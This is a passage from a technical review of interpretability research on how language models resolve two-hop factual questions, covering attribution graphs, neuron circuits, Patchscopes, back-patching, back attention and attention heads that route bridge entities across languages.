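A large part of the problem is that the attention weights are fixed, so the graph shows what an attention head carries from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Dallas". On some prompts, this omits the step of most interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option (B) of three. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The single-prompt method of Franco and colleagues covers much of what an attribution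 graph leaves out here.

### The Dallas prompt in Llama's neurons

CLTs take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. Arora and colleagues asked whether researchers need CLTs at all, since earlier researchers had assumed that circuits made of neurons would be too large to be useful.

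Neurons had looked bad in earlier comparisons for two reasons. The first was that those comparisons used the entries of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, rather than the neuron activations that the layer mixes to produce it. On a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of the activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those entries. The second reason was the scoring method, integrated gradients, which gave noisy results in deep models. Replacing it with RelP closed the remaining gap to sparse autoencoders, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

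RelP leaves the model's forward pass unchanged and alters only how the gradient flows back through it. It treats the nonlinear part of each step as a constant. For example, Llama's neurons use a function called SiLU, which multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28 the output is −0.28, but the curve is flat there, so the ordinary gradient is zero and the neuron's input seems to have no effect. RelP fixes σ(x) at 0.22, which makes the slope 0.22. Multiplying this slope by the input gives −0.28, the neuron's actual output. RelP also treats the attention weights and normalisation factors as constants.

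Llama's MLP layers also multiply pairs of numbers together. If each factor of a product received full credit, the total would be twice the product, so RelP halves the gradient at these points. The score of a neuron with activation v is then

$$\text{score}(v) = v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where m is the metric and the gradient is the modified one. A single backward pass is enough, against ten for integrated gradients in the same experiments.

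For the case study, Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions about state capitals for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used the sum of the five highest logits as the metric and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. The researchers picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into the same kinds of groups that Lindsey and colleagues used. The groups contained six neurons for "capital", six for "state", two for "Dallas", two for "Texas", four for "say a capital" and three for "say Austin".

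The group labels only loosely match what the neurons respond to. Of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". Such neurons are clearly polysemantic, and the groups make sense only in the context of this question.

Arora and colleagues tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

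Steering the "state" neurons didn't change the top answer. They may be redundant, since a question about Dallas and a capital already implies Texas. The attribution metric, which sums the top five logits, may also have overstated their importance. A neuron that raises the logits for Austin, Dallas and Texas equally increases this sum without changing which of them ranks first. In either case, a high attribution score was not enough to show that a group of neurons affected the answer.

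One neuron in layer 23 had a large effect by itself. It had the highest score in the "say a capital" group and, according to its description, responds to the word "is" in text about state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions. On most of them, they could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from Austin to Texas.

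They take this as evidence that the model maps states to capitals internally. The result does suggest that Texas was available as an answer and that this neuron helped the model choose the capital instead. But if the neuron promotes capitals in general, suppressing it would make Austin less likely however the model had reached it, and the word "Dallas" alone could explain why Texas was the next most likely answer. The result is therefore better evidence about the last step than about whether the model used Texas to get to Austin.

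### Comparing the two studies

| | Lindsey and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Units | Features of a trained CLT | The model's own neurons |
| Reconstruction error | Yes | No |
| Explains why heads attend where they do | No | No |
| Test of the Texas step | Replacing Texas with California gives Sacramento | Suppressing Texas gives other states' capitals |
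| Effect tested over many questions | No | Yes, for one "say a capital" neuron |

The swap to California is the best evidence in either study for the bridge route, because a specific replacement answer is harder to explain in any other way. Suppressing the Texas neurons shows only that they help determine which state's capital the model gives. Arora and colleagues found similar groups without a CLT, which shows that the pattern isn't an artefact of using one.

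The agreement between the six groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because Arora and colleagues already knew the categories from the earlier study when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. Another researcher might have sorted the same neurons differently. The steering results depend less on the researchers' judgment, though the researchers did pick one multiplier per group.

### Errors that hide or shorten a chain

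Reconstruction errors appear in an attribution graph as nodes without inputs. If an error node contains part of the information about Texas, a researcher can't trace that part back to Dallas. On a prompt with scrambled spelling, Ameisen and colleagues found that almost all the nodes above the scrambled words were errors, and the graph did not help explain the model's response.

A more serious problem is that a CLT can reproduce an activation through a different mechanism from the model's. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and compared the effects on other features with the graph's predictions, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. When they perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the two changed in similar directions one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph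 is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for the far end of a long chain.

The LessWrong post *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes an error directly relevant to two-hop questions. In a toy model with a known circuit, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) could rewrite a deep, multi-hop circuit as a sum of shallow, one-hop circuits and still match the outputs. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this, since the shallow version may need fewer active features. The post also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where CLTs and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour.

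Ameisen and colleagues had seen something similar on the Copenhagen prompt. Single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of features then reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) graph showed none of this back-and-forth.

This kind of error hides intermediate steps, so it casts doubt on the direct path from Dallas to Austin rather than on the Texas step, which appeared in the graph and was confirmed by the swap. A CLT feature that activates on "Dallas" in a low layer can write to all the layers above it, and it might add a push towards Austin there that Haiku actually computes by way of Texas. Inhibiting the Dallas features can't show whether the direct path is real, because it weakens both routes.

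### Grouping without people

Both studies relied on people to label and group the units. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their supernodes before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. But hand grouping is slow, at one or two hours for a typical graph, and hard to apply consistently to many prompts. The features may also be too narrow to match across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

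*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole procedure for neurons. It describes each neuron's role on a given prompt using an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers. One list shows how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other shows how much the neuron contributed to each likely answer. Looking only at the words near where a neuron is active, as people usually do, can mislead. Beyond the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens became less and less sufficient to explain a neuron's activation.

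The pipeline puts two neurons in the same group if both lists are similar. It measures the similarity of their inputs, p, and of their outputs, q, and combines them as a harmonic mean, 2pq/(p + q), treating negative similarities as zero. Two neurons that respond to the same words (p = 0.9) but have different effects (q = 0.1) get a combined score of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give them 0.5. A clustering algorithm then uses these scores, averaged over all the prompts where both neurons appear, to divide the neurons into a chosen number of groups. Finally, language models write several descriptions of each group, and other models predict the group's profile from each description alone. The pipeline keeps the description that leads to the best prediction.

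On the capital questions, with 64 groups, the unmodified model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting most groups to zero made little difference. Three had effects that matched their descriptions:

| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7%, "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals", which works against Austin | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

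The first result repeats the flip from capital to state without anyone choosing the neurons. "Oklahoma" is an ambiguous replacement because it could be the neighbouring state or the start of "Oklahoma City", that state's capital. The group of neurons behind the "Oklahoma" result also seems to combine the source entity with the bridge entity, which a test of the bridge route has to keep apart. Grouping neurons by hand was more useful for separating the two.

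Arora and colleagues also compared the automatic descriptions of the hand-picked groups for the Dallas question with descriptions by an expert who had the same information. Both sets were about equally good at predicting which words activate a group, with average correlations of 0.77 for the language model and 0.78 for the expert. For the effects on the answer, the language model's descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. A language model did the scoring and may have favoured descriptions in a style like its own.

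In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler method on a third model, Gemma-2-2B, with a separate transcoder for each layer. They give GPT-5 mini a description of every feature in a pruned graph and ask it to group the features into supernodes, which costs about five cents per graph.

The pipeline found a supernode for the bridge entity in 97 of 100 two-hop questions about capitals, half with a US state as the bridge and half with a country. In two of the other three graphs, a person found bridge features that the pipeline had missed, and the last graph had none. GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and can surely recall that Dallas is in Texas, which might bias it toward finding a Texas group. The intervention results don't have this weakness. Setting the bridge supernodes to zero lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling them raised it.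 Doubling also helped on questions that the model being studied had initially got wrong, which suggests that in some of those cases it had represented the right state or country too weakly.

This is the widest support so far for the pattern that Lindsey and colleagues found on one prompt. It also comes from single-layer transcoders, whose features can't skip steps by writing directly to later layers, as features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can.

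*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also uses the swap from Dallas to Oakland to check individual features. When the entity changed, 64% of features carried over from one version of a prompt to another. These were mostly in early layers, while the features that promote a particular answer were in later layers and more specialised. This is roughly what one would expect if the model uses the same circuit for both cities, with a different state and capital for each.

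All these replications use questions about capitals, which are an easy case. The bridge is always a state or a country, and models handled country bridges best in the shortcut-free test of Yang and colleagues. Dallas and Austin also occur together in many documents, so the filter in that test would almost certainly have excluded the Dallas question.

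## What route does a two-hop question take through the model?

The traces of the Dallas question show which features and neurons take part when a model names a capital. In June 2024, before either trace appeared, Biran and colleagues looked for a route that many kinds of two-hop question might share. They studied six ordinary pretrained models. Earlier researchers had mapped such a route precisely only in small models trained on synthetic data.

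On their account, the lower layers identify John Lennon at the word "Imagine". In the middle layers, information about him moves to the last word of the prompt, "is", where the upper layers then retrieve Yoko Ono. The model would be using the same kind of retrieval twice, in two groups of layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* calls this idea the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis.

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They first chose the bridge entities with the most entries, then joined a fact leading to each one with a fact leading away from it. The bridges are therefore unusually well documented. The shortcut filters left between 70,000 and 74,000 questions for each model.

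From these they drew two samples per model, balanced by type of bridge. One contained 172 to 656 questions that the model answered correctly. The other contained 202 to 595 questions that it got wrong, even though it answered each hop correctly when asked separately. Comparing the two samples could show what goes wrong when a model has both facts but fails to combine them.

### Where the two entities become readable

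Biran and colleagues looked for the entities with Patchscopes, which has the model itself describe a saved vector. The table shows how often each entity appeared, as a share of correctly answered questions, and the average layer where it first appeared. "Imagine" stands for the end of the first-hop phrase in any question, and "is" for the end of the prompt.

| Model (layers) | Bridge at "Imagine" | Bridge at "is" | Answer at "is" |
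|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

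In every model, the bridge appeared at "Imagine" on average several layers before the answer appeared at "is". The average gap ranged from 3.6 layers in LLaMA 3 70B, which is small for an 80-layer model, to 9.2 in LLaMA 2 13B. Many individual questions didn't follow this order.

Biran and colleagues regard such figures as lower bounds, because Patchscopes can miss an entity that is present. But their counting method also makes false hits more likely. They inserted each saved vector at every layer of the second run and sampled three continuations each time, which gave each vector in a 32-layer model about a hundred chances to produce the bridge. *Layer-Order Inversion* warns that vectors from low layers often produce noisy text that mentions a common country or city by chance. Ni and Zou later checked how often an unrelated entity of the same type turned up, but Biran and colleagues did not.

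The layer numbers may also be too low, because the second run can finish a lookup that the first run only started. For LLaMA 2 13B, vectors from high layers produced the bridge almost only when inserted after the final layer, which amounts to using the logit lens. The logit lens alone would therefore have detected Lennon at a much later layer than Patchscopes did.

A readable bridge was also a poor predictor of a correct answer. The bridge appeared at "Imagine" in 41–78% of the questions the models got wrong and 46–75% of those they got right.

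### From the source entity to the end of the prompt

Biran and colleagues combined three tests to detect information moving from "Imagine" to "is". They blocked attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. They looked for attention or MLP updates at "is" whose top token under the logit lens was the bridge. They also used Patchscopes to look for the bridge at "is".

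At least one test was positive for 78–97% of correctly answered questions, depending on the model. The first sign of movement appeared on average between layers 10 and 15 in the five smaller models and at layer 29 in LLaMA 3 70B.

Biran and colleagues give no separate figure for blocking attention, so these percentages don't show how often the link between the two positions was necessary. The combined figure also mixes different kinds of evidence, since Patchscopes and the logit lens test for Lennon specifically, while blocking attention doesn't identify what information moves between the positions.

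This leaves open where the model looks up the spouse. It could do both lookups at "Imagine" and send only Ono to the end. In LLaMA 2 13B and both LLaMA 3 models, the answer appeared at "is" earlier, on average, than the bridge did. The averages cover different sets of questions, but they fit poorly with the idea that Lennon usually has to reach "is" before the model can find Ono.

*Layer-Order Inversion* applied the same Patchscopes set-up to two-hop questions from another dataset. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge became readable at the source entity at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at layer 5.2. Readings from such low layers may again depend heavily on lookups in the second run.

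Studies of Gemma models give better evidence for a second lookup at the source entity. Franco and colleagues saw an attention head move Austin from the "Dallas" position, and Zahedi and colleagues found that the model used the state at that position but not at the final word. Gemma and LLaMA could do the lookups in the same order even if the second one happens at different positions.

Biran and colleagues also checked which updates at "is" ranked the model's predicted token highest. In all six models, they found such an update more often among the MLP layers (18–69% of correctly answered questions) than among the attention layers (10–29%). These updates came well after the answer first became readable (about layer 25 versus layer 16 in LLaMA 2 7B). The MLP layers may therefore be strengthening an answer the model has already computed.

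### Resolving the bridge too late

*Hopping Too Late* offers an explanation of why models fail on two-hop questions when they can answer each hop separately. If a model identifies Lennon only in its upper layers, the layers that store the fact about his spouse may have already run. The comparison between right and wrong answers gives this explanation some support.

| Model | Bridge first readable at "Imagine": right / wrong answers | First sign of movement to "is": right / wrong answers |
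|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 / 9.1 | 12.8 / 8.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 17.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 / 11.9 | 10.2 / 7.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 / 29.2 | 29.1 / 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.9 / 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 / 6.3 | 11.2 / 9.3 |

In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on wrong answers than on correct ones, but the delay reached three layers only in LLaMA 3 8B. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier on wrong answers.

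Right and wrong answers differ more in when information moves to "is". In five models, it started moving earlier when the answer was wrong. In LLaMA 3 8B, it left "Imagine" at layer 7.5 on average, before the bridge became readable there at layer 11.9. The error could therefore come from attention reading that position too early rather than from a slow lookup.

However, Biran and colleagues used a looser test for questions the model answered wrongly. Any change in the generated text counted as an effect of blocking attention, whereas for correctly answered questions the model had to stop giving the right answer. A looser test is likely to find its first effect in a lower layer, so it may account for some of the difference.

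### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues tested their explanation by giving the model another chance to use its lower layers. They call the method back-patching. The model first processes the whole question, and the researcher saves the vector at one position in a high layer, for example at "is" in layer 20. The researcher then runs the same question again and, at a lower layer such as layer 8, replaces the vector at that position with the saved one:

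$$h^{\text{second run}}_{\ell_t,\,p} \leftarrow h^{\text{first run}}_{\ell_s,\,p}, \qquad \ell_t < \ell_s$$

Here p is the position, $\ell_s$ the layer that the vector comes from and $\ell_t$ the layer that receives it. The model continues from there and generates an answer. The information it had computed by layer 20 now passes through layers 9 to 20 again. If the model had identified Lennon by layer 20 but stores the fact about his spouse around layer 12, it can now use that fact.

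Back-patching doesn't require the researcher to know which entity is the bridge. It also uses no information from any other prompt, so it can't supply a fact that the model lacks.

For each question that a model had got wrong, Biran and colleagues tried patches with different pairs of layers and counted a success if any pair produced the right answer. Across models, the success rate ranged from 32% to 66% for patches at "Imagine", with Pythia 6.9B the highest, and from 36% to 62% for patches at "is".

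These rates depend on already knowing the right answer and picking the best pair of layers for each question. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some successes could be luck. Questions the model already answered correctly stayed at 100%, but this was almost guaranteed because one pair that left the answer unchanged was enough. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions and that chain of thought would work far better.

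The layers at which patching worked best depended on the position. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at "Imagine" worked best when the vector came from a low layer, where the model normally resolves the first hop. Patches at "is" worked best when they moved a vector from a high layer to a low one, as the explanation predicts if the second hop starts too late. Repeating the layers seems to repair the first hop on some questions and the second on others.

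Back-patching shows that in many failures the model has the facts it needs, and rerunning part of the computation can be enough to produce the answer. It doesn't show that the model originally failed because it resolved the bridge entity too late. The saved vector at "is" may already contain a weak trace of Ono that the second pass strengthens without any new lookup from Lennon. *Layer-Order Inversion* interprets the result similarly, as a boost to the model's early recall of the answer.

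*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) added a control that the original experiment lacked, in which the inserted vector came from another question with a different answer instead of from the same question. The researchers tried 78 pairs of layers and retested the best two. In the second run, moving the same-question vector from layer 19 to layer 10 scored 40.0%, compared with 31.2% for the control. In the third run, that pair had no clear advantage, but moving the vector from layer 16 to layer 13 scored about eight percentage points higher than the control.

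A vector from an unrelated question can't supply the right bridge, yet these controls scored 29–36%. The model could presumably still read the original question from the earlier positions. The paper concludes that effects of this size don't reliably show where a model computes the second hop. Such a control is even more necessary when a success rate is based on the best of several hundred pairs.

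More passes don't always help. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) repeated back-patching up to ten times on the image tokens of models that process both pictures and text. Patches after the first lowered accuracy in all but one combination of task and model. The paper attributes this to vectors drifting further from anything the model saw in training.

### When the bridge beats the answer

In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) attribute many failures to competition between the bridge and the answer. Their questions use a different order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". At "mother", the model can find the bridge, Maria, but it can't yet determine which fact about her is needed, because "spouse" comes later.

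This order separates the two hops more cleanly than the order in "the spouse of the mother of Mozart". *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar sequence in the model it examined. By layer 5, the bridge had a high probability at the first relation's position. In later layers, the answer's probability rose at the second relation's position.

Yu and colleagues trace the effect of single neurons with a method they call logit flow. For neurons in high layers, the score is the change in the log-probability of the predicted token s when they add the neuron's contribution v to the residual stream h:

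$$\text{importance}(v) = \log p(s \mid h + v) - \log p(s \mid h)$$

Neurons in lower layers rarely contribute directly to the answer, so Yu and colleagues score them by how strongly they activate the 300 most important attention neurons, the smallest units inside the attention heads.

On single-hop questions in Llama 2 7B, roughly layers 7 to 20 supplied general information about the person, and layers 20 to 31 used the relation to select one piece of it. The vector at "Mozart" is the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father", so it can't favour his mother, Maria, over his father, Leopold. The difference between the two names grew only at later positions, from about layer 19 or 20.

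They then examined 568 two-hop questions in which all three entities were people, comparing the correct answer with two likely mistakes. One mistake is the bridge, which is Maria in the Mozart example. The other is Constanze, whom the model would name if it skipped "mother" and gave Mozart's own spouse. The correct answer came first in 52.3% of cases, the bridge in 42.4%, and the answer that skips a step in 5.3%.

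In the failures, the end of the prompt drew heavily on the high layers at "mother". According to Yu and colleagues, the model reads Maria from there at about layer 28, which leaves only three or four layers to find her spouse. Those layers contain some of the relevant knowledge and raise the score for Leopold, but the same information raises the score for Maria even more.

Activation patching showed the same pattern as logit flow. In Yu and colleagues' measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, the first relation's position accounted for 5.0% of total importance when the model answered correctly and 18.0% when it answered with the bridge entity instead. For Llama 2 7B, the shares were 1.7% and 5.4%.

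Some of this contrast may come from the method. Logit flow traces whichever token the model predicts, and the model stores Maria at the "mother" position, so when the output is Maria, the trace will lead back there. It is more telling that the bridge was so often the leading mistake, because a model that simply lacked the second fact in its upper layers could have produced many other names.

Yu and colleagues agree with Biran and colleagues that the bridge arrives too late, but they disagree about what happens next. *Hopping Too Late* suggests that the upper layers may lack the second fact, while Yu and colleagues find that these layers use it, but too weakly to overcome the bridge. Each account could fit different questions, and the different word orders make them hard to compare directly.

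Yu and colleagues' remedy, back attention, turns the idea behind back-patching into a trained part of the model. After a normal forward pass, an extra attention layer lets a low layer read vectors from higher layers at any position. It adds what it finds to the input of the low layer, and the model runs again from there. If $h_{\text{low}}$ is that input and $h_{\text{high}}$ holds the vectors from above, the addition is

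$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_{\text{low}}W_Q\,(h_{\text{high}}W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) h_{\text{high}}W_V W_O$$

The W matrices are learned, and d is the size of the vectors that the attention layer compares. Back-patching moves a vector to a lower layer at the same position. Back attention can also move it to another position, so it can carry information about Maria from "mother" to the end of the prompt. In one example that Yu and colleagues inspected, it carried information from layers 27–30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the last position.

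A one-layer transformer trained to add two or three numbers reached 83.8% accuracy without back attention and 93.8% with it, slightly above a two-layer transformer's 92.5%. Yu and colleagues then added back attention to layer 6 of five pretrained models and trained only the new part. Accuracy on Biran and colleagues' two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 3.9% to 34.6% in Qwen2.5 14B.

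The comparison is between a model trained on the task and one that wasn't, so some of the gain could come from learning the question format or the common answers. Yu and colleagues don't report a version that receives similar training without access to higher layers. They varied the position of back attention in an older Llama model on an addition task. Accuracy peaked at 93.2% with layer 6 and fell steadily as they moved it higher, which suggests that rerunning more of the model helps. No such test exists for the factual questions.

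### Heads that carry the bridge

None of these experiments identifies the components that move the bridge. Blocking attention from "Imagine" to "is" disables every head in several layers at once. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) searched for the individual heads that move it in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which have 5,120 heads each.

The study used two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. For each language, it kept a question only if the model answered each hop correctly on its own and failed the shortcut versions in all five languages. Llama had both facts for 10,059 of the English questions but answered 3,538 of them correctly. This compositionality gap of about 65% left 6,521 failures to study.

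To find heads that matter for chaining, Kim and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. A first-hop prompt asks for the bridge, a two-hop prompt asks for the answer without naming the bridge, and a second-hop prompt names the bridge and asks for the answer. For each kind, they estimated a head's importance from how much the model's loss responds to a small change in the strength of that head. They combined the estimates into a bridge routing score:

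$$\mathrm{BRS}(h) = z(I_{\text{first hop}}) + z(I_{\text{two hop}}) - z(I_{\text{second hop}})$$

Here I is the importance of head h on one kind of prompt, and z converts it to standard deviations above the average head. A head with values of 2, 3 and 0.5 scores 2 + 3 − 0.5 = 4.5. A head that matters equally for all factual questions, with a value of 3 on every kind of prompt, scores 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. Subtracting the second-hop term lowers the score of heads that matter even when the prompt supplies the bridge.

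A high score means a head matters when the model has to infer the bridge, but the head could be helping to find the bridge instead of carrying it. The two-hop term also dominates the score. Ranking the heads by that term alone gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.96), although the pool of general candidates was about 60% larger.

The heads with high scores in all five languages formed a general pool of 191 candidates in Llama and 175 in Qwen. Kim and colleagues then mean-ablated each head separately and kept the 70 in Llama and 42 in Qwen whose removal made the right answer less likely. Most of the heads in Llama's final sets lie in layers 14 to 38 of 80. In the closely related LLaMA 3 70B, Biran and colleagues first detected movement to the last position at about layer 29. Qwen's heads lie higher, with a peak between layers 47 and 57.

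Kim and colleagues ablated all the heads in each general pool together and measured the rise in loss on the correct answer. Separately, they doubled the output of the general heads on questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in another language. The table compares the results for each language with those for equally large sets of random heads from the same layers.

| | Llama: rise in loss | Llama: failures rescued | Qwen: rise in loss | Qwen: failures rescued |
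|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 2.07 | 41.0% | 1.15 | 23.0% |
| Chinese | 1.98 | 51.5% | 1.02 | 31.7% |
| Japanese | 1.68 | 51.7% | 0.92 | 12.0% |
| Spanish | 1.87 | 36.9% | 0.84 | 34.8% |
| Random heads | at most 0.05 | 10.2% on average | at most 0.02 | 5.4% on average |

For Korean questions in Llama, the loss rose from 0.72 to 2.79, so the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 49% to 6%. Across both models, ablating the general heads raised the loss 39 to 89 times as much as ablating random heads. These multiples are a poor measure of how much the model depends on the general heads, because they divide by the effect of ablating random heads, which is close to zero. Spanish in Qwen had the highest multiple but the smallest rise in loss, while Korean in Llama had the lowest multiple and the largest rise.

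Some rise in loss was expected because Kim and colleagues had already selected heads whose individual ablation hurt performance. They also don't report how ablating the whole pool affects answers to single-hop questions, so the heads may be important for answering factual questions in general.

The rescues are better evidence about chaining, because doubling the heads corrected wrong answers without adding any facts. But on questions that the models had previously answered correctly, accuracy fell to 89.5% in Llama and 87.3% in Qwen. On a set with equal numbers of originally right and wrong answers, accuracy rose from 50% to 67% in Llama and 58% in Qwen. English scores on MMLU fell by less than two percentage points.

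Kim and colleagues describe the failures as cases in which the model gives too little weight to the heads that carry the bridge. But the strength of the general heads' outputs differed by no more than about 1% between successful and failed runs. The researchers acknowledge that the heads may instead send information in the wrong direction, so their results don't establish what doubling corrects.

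They also don't show directly that the general heads carry the bridge. Kim and colleagues used Patchscopes only to check the heads that matter for particular languages, and they applied it to the whole residual stream at a head's layer. If that stream contains Australia, every head in the layer passes the test, even those that did not help put Australia there.

### The same question in different languages

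To find the language-specific heads, Kim and colleagues removed all the general candidates and took the 204 highest-scoring remaining heads for each language. They then used ablation and Patchscopes to narrow these to 8 to 31 heads per language in Llama and 28 to 87 in Qwen. There is no language-specific set for English.

The selection procedure prevents the general and language-specific sets from sharing any heads. Because it first removes the heads that all five languages have in common, it also makes the language-specific sets look more separate than a simple list of each language's most important heads would.

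Kim and colleagues measure the remaining overlap as the number of heads two sets share, divided by the number of distinct heads across both. The average is 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen. Because the sets differ so much in size, a pair can have a low value even when a sizeable share of the smaller set overlaps. For Korean and Chinese in Qwen the value is 0.097, which works out to 11 shared heads, or about 13% of the 87 Korean heads and 29% of the 38 Chinese ones.

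The sets also depend on the Patchscopes threshold. A head passed if the bridge appeared in at least one trial. When Kim and colleagues required at least three successful trials, 13 heads remained in Llama for Japanese, one for Korean, and none for Chinese or Spanish.

Still, the language-specific heads have some effect. Doubling them corrected 4.8–17.2% of the failures in their own language, compared with 1.6–4.0% for random heads. In Qwen, ablating the Chinese heads raised the loss by 0.93, nearly as much as ablating the general pool.

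In the 2026 conference paper *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues put more emphasis on what languages share. They translated Biran and colleagues' questions into seven languages and traced circuits of neurons and attention heads in Qwen2.5 7B. Many important neurons were the same across languages. For example, one neuron in layer 21 responds to the United States and one in layer 24 responds to Washington, in both English and Italian text.

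Seven of the ten most important heads were also the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. This is consistent with the nearly separate sets that Kim and colleagues found, because Sun and colleagues ranked all the heads without first removing the common ones. Their shared heads correspond more closely to the general pool in the larger models.

Sun and colleagues trace the failures to what the shared heads attend to. Their main example is a question about the capital of the country where the actor Anna Faris is a citizen. In English, a head picks up information from neurons for America, and the model answers "Washington". In Italian, the same head picks up information from neurons for Canada, and the model answers "Toronto". Strengthening the America neurons tenfold and pushing the Canada neurons equally hard in the opposite direction changed the Italian answer to "Washington".

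The intervention is good evidence that the model could still use the right bridge in Italian. But a wrong bridge doesn't fully explain the original mistake, since the capital of Canada is Ottawa, not Toronto. Either the second hop also went wrong, or the model produced Toronto through a looser association with Canada.

Both studies conclude that a model often has the facts available even in a language where it fails, and that a small share of attention heads determines whether it can use them. They differ on what those heads do. If a head carried only Canada, doubling its output should strengthen the wrong answer. So the failures that Kim and colleagues corrected probably involved heads that, at least taken together, already carried some of the right information.

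Sun and colleagues tried to correct the heads by training the 40 most important ones on 2,000 Japanese examples. Accuracy improved in all eight languages, and the average rose from 15.3% to 18.6%. Training the whole model left the average almost unchanged and severely damaged the model's performance on other tasks. However, training the 100 lowest-ranked heads raised the average to 17.6%, achieving about two thirds of the gain from training the top 40. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training only a small part of the model, regardless of which heads are trained.

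## Is the first fact always resolved before the second?

As far as current methods can show, the first fact is not always resolved before the second. Language models answer some two-hop questions with no readable trace of the bridge entity, and on some longer questions the answer becomes readable before the bridge does. These cases may not be true exceptions, because a method can miss a bridge that the model uses or detect an answer that is only a guess.

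### Tasks with and without a readable bridge

Khandelwal and Pavlick compared 18 two-step tasks. They used the same kind of prompt as for the compositionality gap, with solved examples and no named relations. They left the relations unnamed because wording like "the mother of the singer of" might push a model towards working in steps. In the film task, the correct response to "Cape Fear" is 1942, the year its director, Martin Scorsese, was born.

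The study used the logit lens to look for the intermediate value at every token from the new input onwards. It scored the value by reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the value's position in the ranking of all tokens, so the top token scores 1 and the tenth scores 0.1. The main analysis covers Llama 3 3B and includes only examples where the model got both hops and the full question right, which left 12 tasks with enough data.

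When the model had to give the Spanish antonym of an English word, such as "auténtico" for "bogus", the English antonym ("authentic") typically became readable before the Spanish one. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director did not become readable before the year. Results could differ even between tasks with the same structure. When the model had to add 10 or 100 to a number and double the result, how readable an intermediate value was depended on which of the two it added.

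In 82% of individual examples, the intermediate value either ranked first or second at some layer or never entered the top ten. The figure was between 77% and 85% in four other models. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that models have two ways of processing such tasks, compositional and direct.

Accuracy wasn't much higher on tasks with a more readable intermediate value (r² = 0.22, so readability accounts for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy between tasks). The intermediate value was also clearly readable in many cases where the final answer was wrong.

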